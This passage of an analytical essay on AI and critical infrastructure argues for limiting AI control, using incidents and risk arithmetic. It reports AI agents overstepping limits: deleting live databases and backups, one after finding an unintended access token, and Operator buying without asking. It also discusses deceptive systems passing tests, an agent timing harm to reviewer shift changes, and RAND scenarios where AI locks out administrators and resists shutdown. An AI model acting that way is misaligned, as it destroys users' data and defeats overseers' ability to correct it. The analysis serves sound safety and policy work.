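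Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without that record of the existing servers, Terraform started building everything again. He saw a suspiciously long list of new resources, asked the agent about it and cancelled the job. Then he told the agent to find the duplicates and delete them. While it worked, he copied the old state file to the new computer and gave it to the agent for comparison.

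Grigorev didn't notice that the agent had unpacked the old file and replaced the current one with it. The agent then said it would use Terraform's destroy command because that would be "cleaner and simpler". He thought this looked logical and let it go ahead. But the old file also listed the course platform's servers and database. The command deleted all of them, including two and a half years of students' homework and projects, along with the automatic backups.

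Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but that mistake explains only the duplicates, not the deletion. While the state file was missing, a destroy command could not have deleted the course platform, because Terraform had no record of it. Restoring the file added that record, so the agent could now do far more damage with one command, though it was no more skilled than an hour earlier.

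Grigorev had given the agent its access by letting it run Terraform in an account that held both projects. Claude had advised him to keep them separate, but he declined, to save perhaps five to ten dollars a month. He could also have stopped the agent in seconds, as he had earlier that evening. He had formal authority over the destroy command and advance notice of it, but he couldn't use that authority effectively because he didn't know what the command would delete.

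AWS support found a backup that did not appear in Grigorev's account and restored it after 24 hours. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows of students' answers. The data seems to have survived because neither he nor the agent could see this backup. He has since put backups outside Terraform's control, turned on deletion protection, and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. Any of these measures would have reduced the harm, and deletion protection would probably have been the easiest.

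Claude Code belongs in the row of weak systems only by comparison with what AI could do by November. It could write software, and its advice about separate projects was better than its user's decision.

Two similar accidents were harder to excuse. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with information on more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on changes, Fortune (2025) reported. The freeze evidently did not remove the agent's ability to make changes. In April 2026, an agent working in a test environment for PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental firms, had a problem with its credentials. According to Gizmochina, it found an access token in a separate file and used it to delete the live data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* adds that the same call deleted the backups and that the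 outage lasted 30 hours. Someone had left the token where the agent could find it, but apparently nobody had meant the agent to use it, so this power was somewhere between granted and acquired.

### Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. Their work did not cause the catastrophe Bostrom imagined.

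Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding real problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline of the advances covers about six weeks. A week before the announcement, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035. Claude was not the only AI this capable, since OpenAI had solved Navier-Stokes, another of the most prestigious problems in mathematics, in September (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

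Proving the theorem took a lot of ability, but Claude needed little power to do it. It needed plenty of computing and the means to write and test proofs, but nobody had a reason to connect it to a bank, an aircraft or a power station for the task. Claude produced 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a mathematical argument step by step. The proof would have no further effect until people decided to use it.

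They didn't have to take Claude's word for it, either. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists what the independent mathematicians checked the next day:

- whether the formal statement in the code matched the hypothesis as mathematicians understand it
- whether the code compiled
- whether it proved that statement
- whether it exploited a bug in the core of Lean

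This gave people effective authority over a proof that none of them had read through. People are rarely in such a good position. An engineer advised to close a switch, for example, has no program that can certify the advice, and may have to choose between trusting it and working the problem out again.

Yudkowsky, whom both Williams and Mowshowitz quote, compared the proof to a company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. The uranium isn't weapons-grade, but the process that made it might be able to enrich it further. He expects methods that work on mathematics to work on anything that can be tested, including making better AI. Williams thinks the skill may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. If Yudkowsky is right, Claude's lack of power during the proof is a poor guide to how long such systems will lack it. The absence of harm is also weak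 evidence that restrictions work, because a system has little occasion to test them while working on a proof.

### Malfunction and misalignment

Stix and colleagues distinguish two possible triggers for a loss of control, misalignment and "pure malfunctions". A simple way to tell them apart is to ask whether correct information and working parts would have prevented the harm. MCAS malfunctioned, since it would not have pushed the plane's nose down if the sensor had been right. The boat-racing agent was misaligned because it would have kept circling however well it could see the course.

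Knight's router clearly malfunctioned too. On balance, Grigorev's agent also malfunctioned, since it was trying to delete duplicates as he had asked but had the wrong record of what they were. However, a careful engineer would have checked the record before destroying anything, so the agent's haste could be seen as a bad propensity rather than a malfunction. This objection is stronger for the agent at PocketOS, which went looking for credentials, and for Replit's, which acted during a freeze. Malfunction and misalignment become harder to distinguish as systems make more of their own choices.

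Stix and colleagues point out that solving alignment would not remove the danger of malfunctions. They use the term "state of vulnerability" for a situation in which advanced AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control, and only a trigger is missing. Knight was in a small version of this state from 2005 to 2012. Its servers were connected to the market and contained a program that could not stop on its own, so someone only had to set a flag to trigger a failure.

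Capability scores would have been a poor guide to the harm in these cases. MCAS and Knight's router would have scored lowest, yet MCAS contributed to 346 deaths and the router lost $460 million. Claude Code, which took a course platform offline for a day, would have scored much higher. Claude in November would have scored highest, and it proved a theorem and harmed nobody. The accidents show that serious harm doesn't require much capability. A handful of chosen cases can't show how capability and harm are related in general, though, and more capable systems may well tend to receive more power.

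More capability might have prevented some of the harm. A better MCAS could have compared two sensors, and Grigorev would have kept his database online if he had taken Claude's advice. For a given amount of power, then, a more capable system may cause fewer accidents, although it could do more damage if it were misaligned. A more capable system can also make an accident worse by acting on its own mistakes. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer whom TechTarget interviewed, warns that an agent may base further actions on one wrong decision. Something similar happened to Grigorev, when a missing file led to duplicates and the cleanup deleted the original.

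Knight's router, MCAS and Grigorev's agent did nothing to keep or widen their control. MCAS kept pushing the nose down after the pilots had raised it only because it was responding to the sensor again, and it stayed off when the earlier Lion Air captain used the cutout switches. Knight's router would have stopped if someone had disconnected it, and Grigorev's agent, Claude Code, stopped the first time he told it to. These three accidents are good evidence for limits that contain mistakes, but not for limits that must hold against a system looking for a way around them. The agent at PocketOS did widen its access, by finding and using a token that nobody had meant it to have. Grigorev says anyone with command-line access can still switch off his own deletion protection.

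## The argument for withholding control, premise by premise

Knight, Boeing and Grigorev could each have avoided much of the harm by limiting what a program was able to change, without making the program any cleverer. The argument for withholding control extends this lesson from single accidents to catastrophes. It draws mostly on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute and on the playbook by Stix and colleagues, and it has five premises:

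1. An AI system can cause a catastrophe only through processes that reach the world.
2. People can identify the processes able to carry catastrophic harm.
3. A system's access to those processes depends mainly on what people grant it.
4. Nobody can yet assure that a system is aligned or reliable.
5. Refusing or bounding the grants costs less than the harm to expect from making them.

The conclusion is that people should not let AI systems control critical processes, at least while premise 4 holds. If premise 2 or 3 is false, withholding control won't prevent the catastrophe. If premise 5 is false, withholding control might prevent the catastrophe, but people would still be better off granting control.

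### What an AI would have to reach

The American research organisation RAND examined the physical side of premise 1 in a May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, explains that he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

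They found that nuclear weapons would probably not cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would survive because the population is so large and widely spread. Disease was a more plausible cause. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species, but a combination of pathogens might come close to killing everyone. The AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, but a few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases would, which is less than the mass of plastic people make in a year.

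In any of these scenarios, the AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need all four to succeed, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. Withholding control is an attempt to deny the AI the second of the four.

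RAND's standard is extinction, though, which is much harder to meet than catastrophe. A nuclear war that spared a few million people would count as a failed attempt. Lesser catastrophes also require less of the AI. A faulty system that ran a continent's power grid could black it out with no intent to harm, no deception, and engineers still there to maintain it. Of RAND's four requirements, only control over a physical system would still be needed. This is a good reason to concentrate on access, since denying an AI access helps against accidents as well as against a hostile AI.

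Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI in control of people would not need to control machines. Such an AI could order one part of the population to kill another, or have a few people make weapons under some pretext. Past genocides needed little technology. But this objection starts with an AI that already rules, so it explains what could follow a loss of control, not how that loss would happen.

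The objection shows that premise 1 is false if "processes" means only machines, because chains of command, payrolls and legislatures also affect the world. If "processes" includes institutions, premise 1 is true almost by definition, but premise 2 becomes harder to defend because there are many more processes to identify.

The number of physical processes may also grow. In separate work on robotics, RAND warns that there could be millions of robots that a single software update would turn over to a hostile AI.

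### Identifying critical processes

Stix and colleagues drew up an initial list of high-stakes settings, based partly on other researchers' loss-of-control scenarios. The three settings are critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research, which they included because AI that speeds up its own development might set off an explosion in capability. Governments also list critical sectors. The European Union's cybersecurity directive covers energy, transport, banking, health, drinking water and space, among others. The American list leaves out some of the EU's sectors but includes dams and nuclear reactors.

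These lists overlap considerably, which is some support for premise 2. But the playbook's infrastructure and military entries rest on only two concrete scenarios each, so they may mostly reflect what people have thought to worry about. RAND's results add to this concern, because its team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, which anyone would put on a list of critical processes. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the RAND report calls the greenhouse gases "a true extinction threat", although it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in producing them. That threat would come from chemical manufacturing, which the playbook doesn't list and most people don't think about.

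A deeper objection comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies to AI. Perrow argued that we should expect accidents in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, meaning that a failure in one quickly affects the next. Several small failures combine and spread faster than operators can work out what is happening. If he is right, inspecting the parts one at a time would not reveal the danger, so no list of critical processes can be complete.

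Researchers in a rival school study high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which run hazardous systems with very few accidents. They attribute this record to constant vigilance, learning from near misses, and letting the people closest to a problem stop the work. The Federation doubts that these habits will transfer easily to AI, because they developed within single, tightly run organisations, while AI systems often span several.

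It may be better to judge a process by its features than by its sector, including how fast a failure would spread, whether someone could stop it in time, and whether anyone could undo the damage. Half a million household heaters would not appear on a list of critical sectors, but a grid operator who asked how much demand could switch at once would find them. Premise 2 is therefore fairly secure for obvious cases, which is enough to justify refusing control in those cases. It is doubtful for harm that arises from combinations, so it does not show that everything else is safe.

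### How AI systems get access

According to The Sociable, RAND's team considered three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government might deliberately put AI into the chain of decisions. An AI might deceive decision-makers with political messages or false technical data. Or an AI might take control without authorisation, probably through computer networks, at a future time when nuclear safeguards were weak.

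Only the first of these is a grant in the ordinary sense. In the second, people keep their formal authority but lose the accurate information they need to use it. The third is acquired power. The word "mainly" in premise 3 matters because it allows for exceptions, such as the OpenAI models that broke out of a test in 2026. A sufficiently capable system might make such exceptions common.

The access a system is granted still matters if it tries to gain more, because it determines where the system starts. An agent with a network connection and a login has more ways to expand its access than one with neither. RAND similarly thinks existing safeguards could reduce the risks from robots if people apply them properly. People don't always do so, as Knight's unread warning emails showed.

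### The joint statement of November 2025

People who disagree about most other things support Premise 4. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, is a joint statement by Narayanan and Kapoor with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. He, Kapoor and Larsen had spent two days at a workshop that July looking for strongly held disagreements about the near term, and were surprised to find none.

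In point 6 of the statement, they agree that alignment is unsolved and that, on the current trajectory, AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that tests don't detect. They therefore want people to treat all AI systems as possibly misaligned and "not give them enough power to pose a catastrophic risk if misaligned".

Point 7 has the heading "AIs must not make important decisions or control critical systems", but the text under it opposes only *autonomous* control by *current* AI systems. Its extreme examples are data centres, nuclear weapons, tech companies and government decision-making. If a recommendation counts as a decision, an agent that recommends which switch an engineer should close would violate the heading but not the text.

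A footnote to point 7 gives the view of the *AI 2027* side alone. It thinks handing over important responsibilities to future AI systems may make sense once someone has rigorously shown that the systems are aligned, adequately controlled, or both. It adds that nobody is close to that level of assurance. Although this side is more worried about superintelligence, it raises the possibility of a handover because it expects other controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so that safety eventually has to depend on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to still have plenty of work controlling AI and deciding how to use it.

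The statement also covers reliability, the other half of premise 4. An AI can do a task well on average, but its worst attempt can be far worse than any person's. A human travel agent might book an inconvenient flight to Paris but wouldn't book one to London by accident. The authors would not be surprised if, even in 2029, an AI sometimes failed to book the flight at all and then lied that it had.

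Some failures of this kind have already happened. Stix and colleagues describe how OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase when a user had asked it only to find the cheapest option, although OpenAI had trained it to ask before taking irreversible actions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool that the software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is a good sign of sepsis but comes too late to warn the doctor.

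Nobody can assure the alignment or reliability of human operators either, and they run power grids anyway, so it would be unreasonable to demand perfection from AI. But people have long experience of how human operators fail, and two engineers rarely make the same mistake at the same time, whereas copies of one model can. In a paper on AI agents, RAND expects their unpredictable behaviour to become an ongoing part of the risks that companies and governments face.

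### Earning trust in small tasks

Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations already have a way to deal with premise 4. Before anyone let an AI system make consequential decisions, it would have to perform reliably in less critical work. They apply this to the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that takes the goal of making paperclips so literally that it uses up the resources people need to live. Long before it had that much power, someone might have sent it to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

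This is a good answer to carelessness, but it takes a long time. If a system makes no serious errors in n actions, and its errors are random, one can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that an agent makes a serious error less than once in 100,000 actions therefore takes about 300,000 actions without one, or 300 days at 1,000 actions a day. Showing a rate below one in a million would take more than eight years. Ten copies could do it in 300 days, but only if they worked in different enough conditions to fail independently. The tests also have to resemble the job the system will get, which Epic's did not.

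Deception is harder to deal with. A system with hidden aims might behave well in small tasks because it expects larger ones to follow. Suppose a company has 100 candidate systems, of which 50 are reliable, 49 are careless and one is deceptive. The company tests them on small tasks and eliminates the 49 careless ones. The deceptive one and the 50 reliable ones pass. The company now has much less to fear from accidents, but its chance of picking the deceptive system has nearly doubled, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 51.

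Narayanan and Kapoor recognise the problem and note that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour. They call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a model's internals, which gives them evidence that does not depend on its behaviour. Better AI also improves the detection of deception, and there are further defences outside the system. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, including the claim that control without alignment is enough.

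The evidence so far doesn't settle this for either side. The Federation of American Scientists notes that some models can detect when they are being tested, which makes a good test result harder to interpret. It also reports the criticism that many demonstrations of scheming use artificial settings or prompts that encourage it. The main open question is whether methods for detecting deception will improve as fast as the ability to deceive. Until that is known, a clean record is a reason to give a system larger tasks, but a weak one if people could not survive its failure at them.

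### What reliability, review and limits each achieve

Some invented numbers make premise 5 easier to test. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and makes a serious error once in every 100,000. That is 365,000 actions and 3.65 serious errors a year. The expected yearly loss is

L = N × p × (1 − c) × D

where N is the number of actions a year, p is the chance that an action is a serious error, c is the share of those errors that people catch in time, and D is the average damage from an error that gets through.

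Making the agent ten times more reliable divides p by ten, so the expected number of errors falls to 0.365 a year. If people catch 90% of the errors instead, an expected 0.365 a year get through. Capping the damage at a tenth of its previous level leaves 3.65 expected errors a year, each a tenth as bad. If every error does the same damage, each measure cuts the expected loss by 90%.

Real errors vary a great deal in how much damage they do. Suppose that 99 in 100 cost $10,000, while the remaining one costs $100 million. The average is about $1 million, nearly all of it from the rare disaster. Now suppose that the owner can limit the damage from any one error to $1 million, and that reviewers are equally good at catching large and small errors:

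| Arrangement | Errors that take effect per year | Expected yearly loss | Chance of a $100 million error within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 3.65 | $3.69 million | 31% |
| Ten times more reliable | 0.365 | $0.37 million | 3.6% |
| People catch 90% | 0.365 | $0.37 million | 3.6% |
| Damage capped at $1 million | 3.65 | $0.07 million | 0 |

The cap does best even though the agent makes as many mistakes as before, because it removes the rare disaster. The cap also depends less on a good estimate of the error rate. If the real rate is ten times higher than the tests suggested, the capped agent costs $0.7 million a year, and the chance of a $100 million error is still zero.

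Catching 90% of the errors is hard. Reviewing 1,000 actions a day at one minute each takes almost 17 hours, or two people's full shifts, and the two reviewers together would see a serious error about once every 100 days. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such reviewers to end up approving actions without properly checking them, or the arrangement to lose out to a less safe one.

Greater reliability can also weaken review. If the agent were ten times more reliable, reviewers would see a serious error about once every 1,000 days, and the Federation warns that people may become complacent as AI improves. If their catch rate fell from 90% to 50%, the two safeguards together would reduce the expected loss by a factor of 20 rather than 100.

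Improved reliability can also easily leave the public no safer, because a good record is the usual reason for giving a system more to do. Suppose that after the tenfold improvement, the owner lets the agent take 10,000 actions a day instead of 1,000. It again makes 3.65 serious errors a year. The expected loss also returns to its level before the improvement if the owner keeps the agent at 1,000 actions a day but connects it to equipment where each error does ten times the damage. If the owner does both, the expected loss is ten times what it was before the agent improved.

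### When the errors are not random

The formula assumes that errors occur at random among the agent's actions. That assumption fails if the agent intends harm or if someone has stolen its login, and most of the calculation is then invalid.

The Federation discusses a similar formula from national security, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence. Experts have warned against reading it as a literal equation, partly because threat actors adapt. Unlike the poliovirus, a ransomware gang deliberately looks for vulnerable targets, such as computers that nobody has updated.

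Suppose the reviewers in the example miss one error in ten because they pay less attention at shift changes. Random errors are spread over the whole day, so the reviewers catch 90% of them. A hostile agent that had noticed the pattern would act at a shift change, when the reviewers might catch almost nothing. It would also choose the $100 million action instead of a typical one. One such action in a year would cost about 270 times the expected loss in the table's row for review. The agent's earlier error rate would be irrelevant, because the agent was never trying to cause harm while people were measuring that rate.

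A cap holds up better because it does not depend on the system's goals. But the $1 million cap in the example applies to each error, and the agent takes 1,000 actions a day, so the damage could reach $1 billion a day if every action were harmful. The owner therefore also needs a limit on total losses, such as a circuit breaker that halts the agent once losses pass a threshold. Stock markets adopted new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part. The system must also be unable to change the limit, a condition that Grigorev's deletion protection does not meet.

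### Whether withholding control is worth the cost

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that limiting what an AI system may do also limits its usefulness. Withholding control can also cause harm. For example, if an engineer has to approve every switch after a storm, people may be without electricity for longer, including some who depend on medical equipment at home.

Suppose that letting the agent act alone is worth $5 million a year more than using it as an adviser. With no safeguard, the expected loss is $3.69 million a year, so granting control yields an expected net gain of $1.31 million a year, despite the 31% chance of a $100 million error within ten years. If the worst error cost $1 billion instead, the expected loss would be about $36.5 million a year and the owner should refuse. With the $1 million cap, the expected loss is $0.07 million a year in either case. Even if the cap sometimes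 interrupted useful work and cost $500,000 a year, the expected net gain would be $4.43 million a year.

So premise 5 is more convincing as a reason to limit AI's control than as a reason to refuse it. Besides circuit breakers, Narayanan and Kapoor list several other ways to limit control, such as fail-safes that put a malfunctioning system into a safe state and designs that make a system's actions reversible. Refusal makes more sense where no such limit is possible. Stix and colleagues would refuse AI direct control of nuclear weapons regardless of the benefits and safeguards.

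These figures work for accidents because someone could, in principle, count the accidents, but there is no such record for catastrophic misalignment. Narayanan and Kapoor call it a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. More measurements settled whether it would hit. They are wary of basing policy on estimated probabilities of catastrophe. AI Futures Project objects to treating speculative risks as a separate category and giving them low priority.

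Even without an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, we can calculate how high it would have to be to justify withholding control. If withholding control costs $5 million a year and would prevent a catastrophe costing $500 billion, it is worth doing if the yearly chance of that catastrophe is above one in 100,000. This helps when the loss has a plausible upper limit. Without one, we could imagine a loss large enough to justify refusing almost any use of AI, including those that save lives.

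Vermeer rejects that kind of reasoning as a case for shutting AI down. He argues in Scientific American that people care a great deal about AI's benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe, even extinction. His objection is weaker against withholding control, which gives up only some of those benefits. A hospital can still use an AI to read scans, and an electricity company can still use one to identify power lines that are about to fail.

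Premise 5 also covers losses that fall outside the company. The owner of the agent receives the $5 million, while customers without power may bear much of the $100 million loss. An owner that counts only the damage it has to pay for will grant the agent too much control, and competition from less careful rivals could push it to grant even more.

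## Limiting AI authority over critical infrastructure

Governments share responsibility for the reliability of essential services with the companies that run them. In the United States, the Critical Infrastructures Protection Act of 2001 defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The definition depends on the effects of a loss, so both a data centre and a dam can qualify.

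The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS 2, instead lists eleven sectors of "high criticality", from energy to digital infrastructure, and seven "other critical sectors", such as food, waste management and chemicals. It therefore covers chemical manufacturing, which the playbook by Stix and colleagues does not. But a list of sectors isn't enough to decide what to let an AI control, because a power company's billing software and its switches belong to the same sector.

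### How a fault spreads

Perrow's idea of tight coupling is more useful for that decision. Suppose three identical power lines run side by side, each able to carry 100 megawatts (MW) and each carrying 60. If one fails, its load shifts at once to the other two, which then carry 90 MW each, and the fault stops there. If each line had 10 MW less slack and was carrying 70 MW, the same failure would put 105 MW on each remaining line. Protective switches would then disconnect those lines too, unless someone cut demand or redirected the power.

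Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about infrastructure in general. Electricity, transport, finance and health care depend on one another, but a failure in one won't necessarily bring down the rest, because spare capacity, alternative suppliers and emergency services may contain it.

The time operators have to act matters as well as slack. A slightly overloaded line heats up slowly, so they may have several minutes, whereas a large gap between supply and demand leaves them a few seconds. Reversibility also matters. An engineer can put a disconnected line back into service the same day, but a burned-out transformer has to be replaced.

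AI can create dependencies between infrastructure systems that have no physical link. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri et al., 2026), a survey of the most advanced AI in critical infrastructure from the Australian science agency CSIRO, points out that a water company and a railway may rely on the same model, data source or software supplier. An error there could affect both at once. The survey organises the risks around five questions: what new abilities AI gives attackers and defenders, how a compromise gets in, how a failure spreads, who controls the outcome, and whether the organisation can respond. It argues that sorting risks by type of attack, as security researchers usually do, hides how these factors interact.

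### Control systems and where AI enters them

Engineers call the computers that run physical equipment "operational technology" to distinguish them from office computers. The basic unit is a control loop. In a water tower, a sensor measures the level, a small industrial computer compares it with a target that an operator has set, and a pump starts or stops. The loop runs all day without anyone's approval, so withholding control from AI doesn't mean going back to running everything by hand.

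Larger systems add layers of supervision above such loops. The Purdue model is the standard description of these layers, and it also appears in the main official guidance on the subject, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote the guidance with seven other agencies from six countries.

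| Purdue level | What it contains | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Supplies data for training models |
| 1 | Controllers for a single process | Small models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| 2 | Software and screens for supervising that process | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
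| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for planning, analysis and security |

According to CISA and ASD's ACSC, the AI used at levels 0 to 3 consists mostly of predictive models trained for one purpose. Language models are more typical of the business networks, where they may work on data exported from the lower levels.

The level is only a rough guide to an AI's authority. The AI may forecast demand, advise an operator, set the targets that ordinary controllers follow, or operate the equipment directly. Setting targets can amount to direct control. If an AI sets the water tower's target level to zero, the ordinary controller will empty the tower.

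### How far adoption has gone

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, that AI is becoming essential to managing the American energy grid, transport and communications, and that operators are adopting it faster than they can make it safe. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and acquired security problems they still have. They also observe that AI itself depends on data centres, power, water and telecommunications. A company that relied on a remote AI to restore electricity might be unable to use it if the outage also cut power to the data centre.

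A Deloitte survey of the power industry found that 35% to 52% of respondents had deployed AI for infrastructure maintenance, depending on the use, compared with 32% to 37% for planning and design. For 19 of the 20 uses in the survey, more companies had deployed AI than were still running pilots. The sample was executives from 60 investor-owned utilities in April 2026, according to T&D World's *Deloitte*, a trade-press account of the survey. With a sample that small, five percentage points is three companies, so the ranking of uses means little and the overall level of deployment is more informative.

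The number of AI uses in the power sector is a poor measure of AI's authority, because a model that spots a rotting pole and a model that can switch off a street would each count as one use. Most of the uses that companies describe are forecasts or advice. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that utilities use AI to predict demand, weather and outages and to find trees growing too near the lines. It also says that Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City, uses AI for customer service, inspection and mapping. But it lists demand response too, in which a utility adjusts customers' consumption, and the pooling of many small energy resources. An error in either of these could move a lot of power at once.

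Regulators are still finding out where AI is used in critical infrastructure. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to report every use of AI in their operations and their policies for it. The commission's definition of AI covers systems that only make predictions or recommendations as well as those that make decisions, so the reports will be much more useful if they also record what each system can change.

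Companies may struggle to answer that. In *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026), one expert says most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or done, or why. Somewhat reassuringly, Wilden also reports that such gaps are holding back wider use. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, argues that industrial companies are adopting AI faster than they are learning to monitor their own control systems. Lee runs a company that sells security for those systems, but the New York order points to the same problem.

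### Two failures without superintelligence

In July 2025, Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND published *Not Just Superintelligence*, a set of short scenarios, two of which concern infrastructure. Stix and colleagues quote from both and estimate what the two scenarios would cost.

In the scenario "CyberChain Reaction", organisations adopt an AI that defends computer networks. It works well, and by 2027 many sectors use it. In 2028 it begins to pursue perfect security and classifies human delay as a risk. It locks administrators out, and when they try to shut it down, it treats the attempt as an attack and restricts access further. Hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI is hard to remove because it is embedded in backups and in firmware, the basic software inside devices. Recovery is slow because there are few staff and they can't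 access the records.

In the other scenario, AI systems optimise energy use. As further savings become harder to find, the systems cause longer and more frequent blackouts. Consumers buy batteries, which adds to demand, and the systems respond by taking control of power stations and holding back battery production. By 2028 some of the systems block human intervention altogether. Countries then remove AI from their infrastructure, but public services deteriorate without it.

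The systems in both scenarios are misaligned because they pursue a narrow goal too far, and they have enough power for that to matter. They could cause a catastrophe without hating anyone or being able to outthink all of humanity. Both scenarios are weakest in explaining how the systems get that power. An energy optimiser has no obvious way to gain control of a battery factory, and a security program can revoke an administrator's account only if somebody allowed it to or failed to stop it. The scenarios are more useful for deciding which permissions to refuse than for predicting what will happen.

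The cost estimates are very rough. For the blackouts, Stix and colleagues assume that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the United States and the EU goes unmet for three months. The low end is 82 million megawatt-hours. At $10,000 per megawatt-hour, a value chosen to reflect what an outage costs customers, the total is $0.82 trillion (the playbook misprints this as billion). The high end, at $15,000 per megawatt-hour, is $3.69 trillion.

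For CyberChain Reaction, the estimated damage ranges from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion. In 2017, Hurricane Maria did damage to Puerto Rico equal to 87% of the island's annual output, and the upper figure applies that percentage to the American economy. That is probably far too high, because the hurricane destroyed buildings and power lines that a computer lockout would leave standing. Even the lower figures would make either event a catastrophe by any ordinary standard.

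### What each limit stops and misses

Thapa and colleagues use the term "bounded deployment" for an AI system whose owner has deliberately limited its authority, its connections and how far its mistakes can spread. Engineers can impose these limits in several ways, and each fails in a different way.

The simplest limit is a read-only connection. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that operators push data out of the control network to the AI, preferably over a one-way link, so that the AI has no standing access to the network. If the link carries data only in that direction, neither the AI nor an intruder who has taken over the AI can use it to send commands back.

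A one-way link does not protect against bad advice, however. In an example from Thapa and colleagues, a grid operator has an AI assistant that reads manuals, incident reports and supplier notices but does not operate any switches itself. Someone tampers with one of those sources, and during an emergency the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. An engineer short of time accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. Other tools then reuse the same wrong information, which delays the recovery.

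If an AI must send commands, least privilege limits which ones it can send. The security program in CyberChain Reaction could have had permission to block suspicious traffic but not to remove administrators or write to firmware. This stops an AI from straying into other work, though it can still do its permitted work badly. A better model can do more with the same permissions, so Stix and colleagues advise owners to review those permissions whenever they replace the model.

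A hard limit restricts how far a permitted command can go. A controller separate from the AI has to enforce it, rejecting or trimming any command beyond a fixed range. Knight Capital's router and Boeing's MCAS lacked an effective hard limit. Like the cap on damage, a hard limit works whatever the cause of the error, but only for the quantities engineers thought to limit. The controller also depends on its own measurements, so it shouldn't rely on the same sensor as the AI.

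Owners can also confine an AI to actions that people can undo. Stix and colleagues give the example of an AI that manages an email inbox. It doesn't need permission to delete messages, because archiving them tidies the inbox just as well and the user can get them back. Similarly, a grid operator could let an AI adjust a battery's output but not change the settings that protect a transformer. However, undoing an action doesn't always undo its effects. If an AI cuts power to a street, an engineer can restore it in a minute, but a patient's breathing machine may already have stopped.

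An automatic cut-out disconnects the AI when something goes wrong. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to set performance and safety thresholds below which the equipment returns to ordinary automation or manual control. Cut-outs work well against sudden failures, but a slow error can continue for weeks without crossing any threshold, particularly if the AI becomes less accurate as conditions drift from its training data. A threshold that is too sensitive causes needless shutdowns, and operators who see many false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

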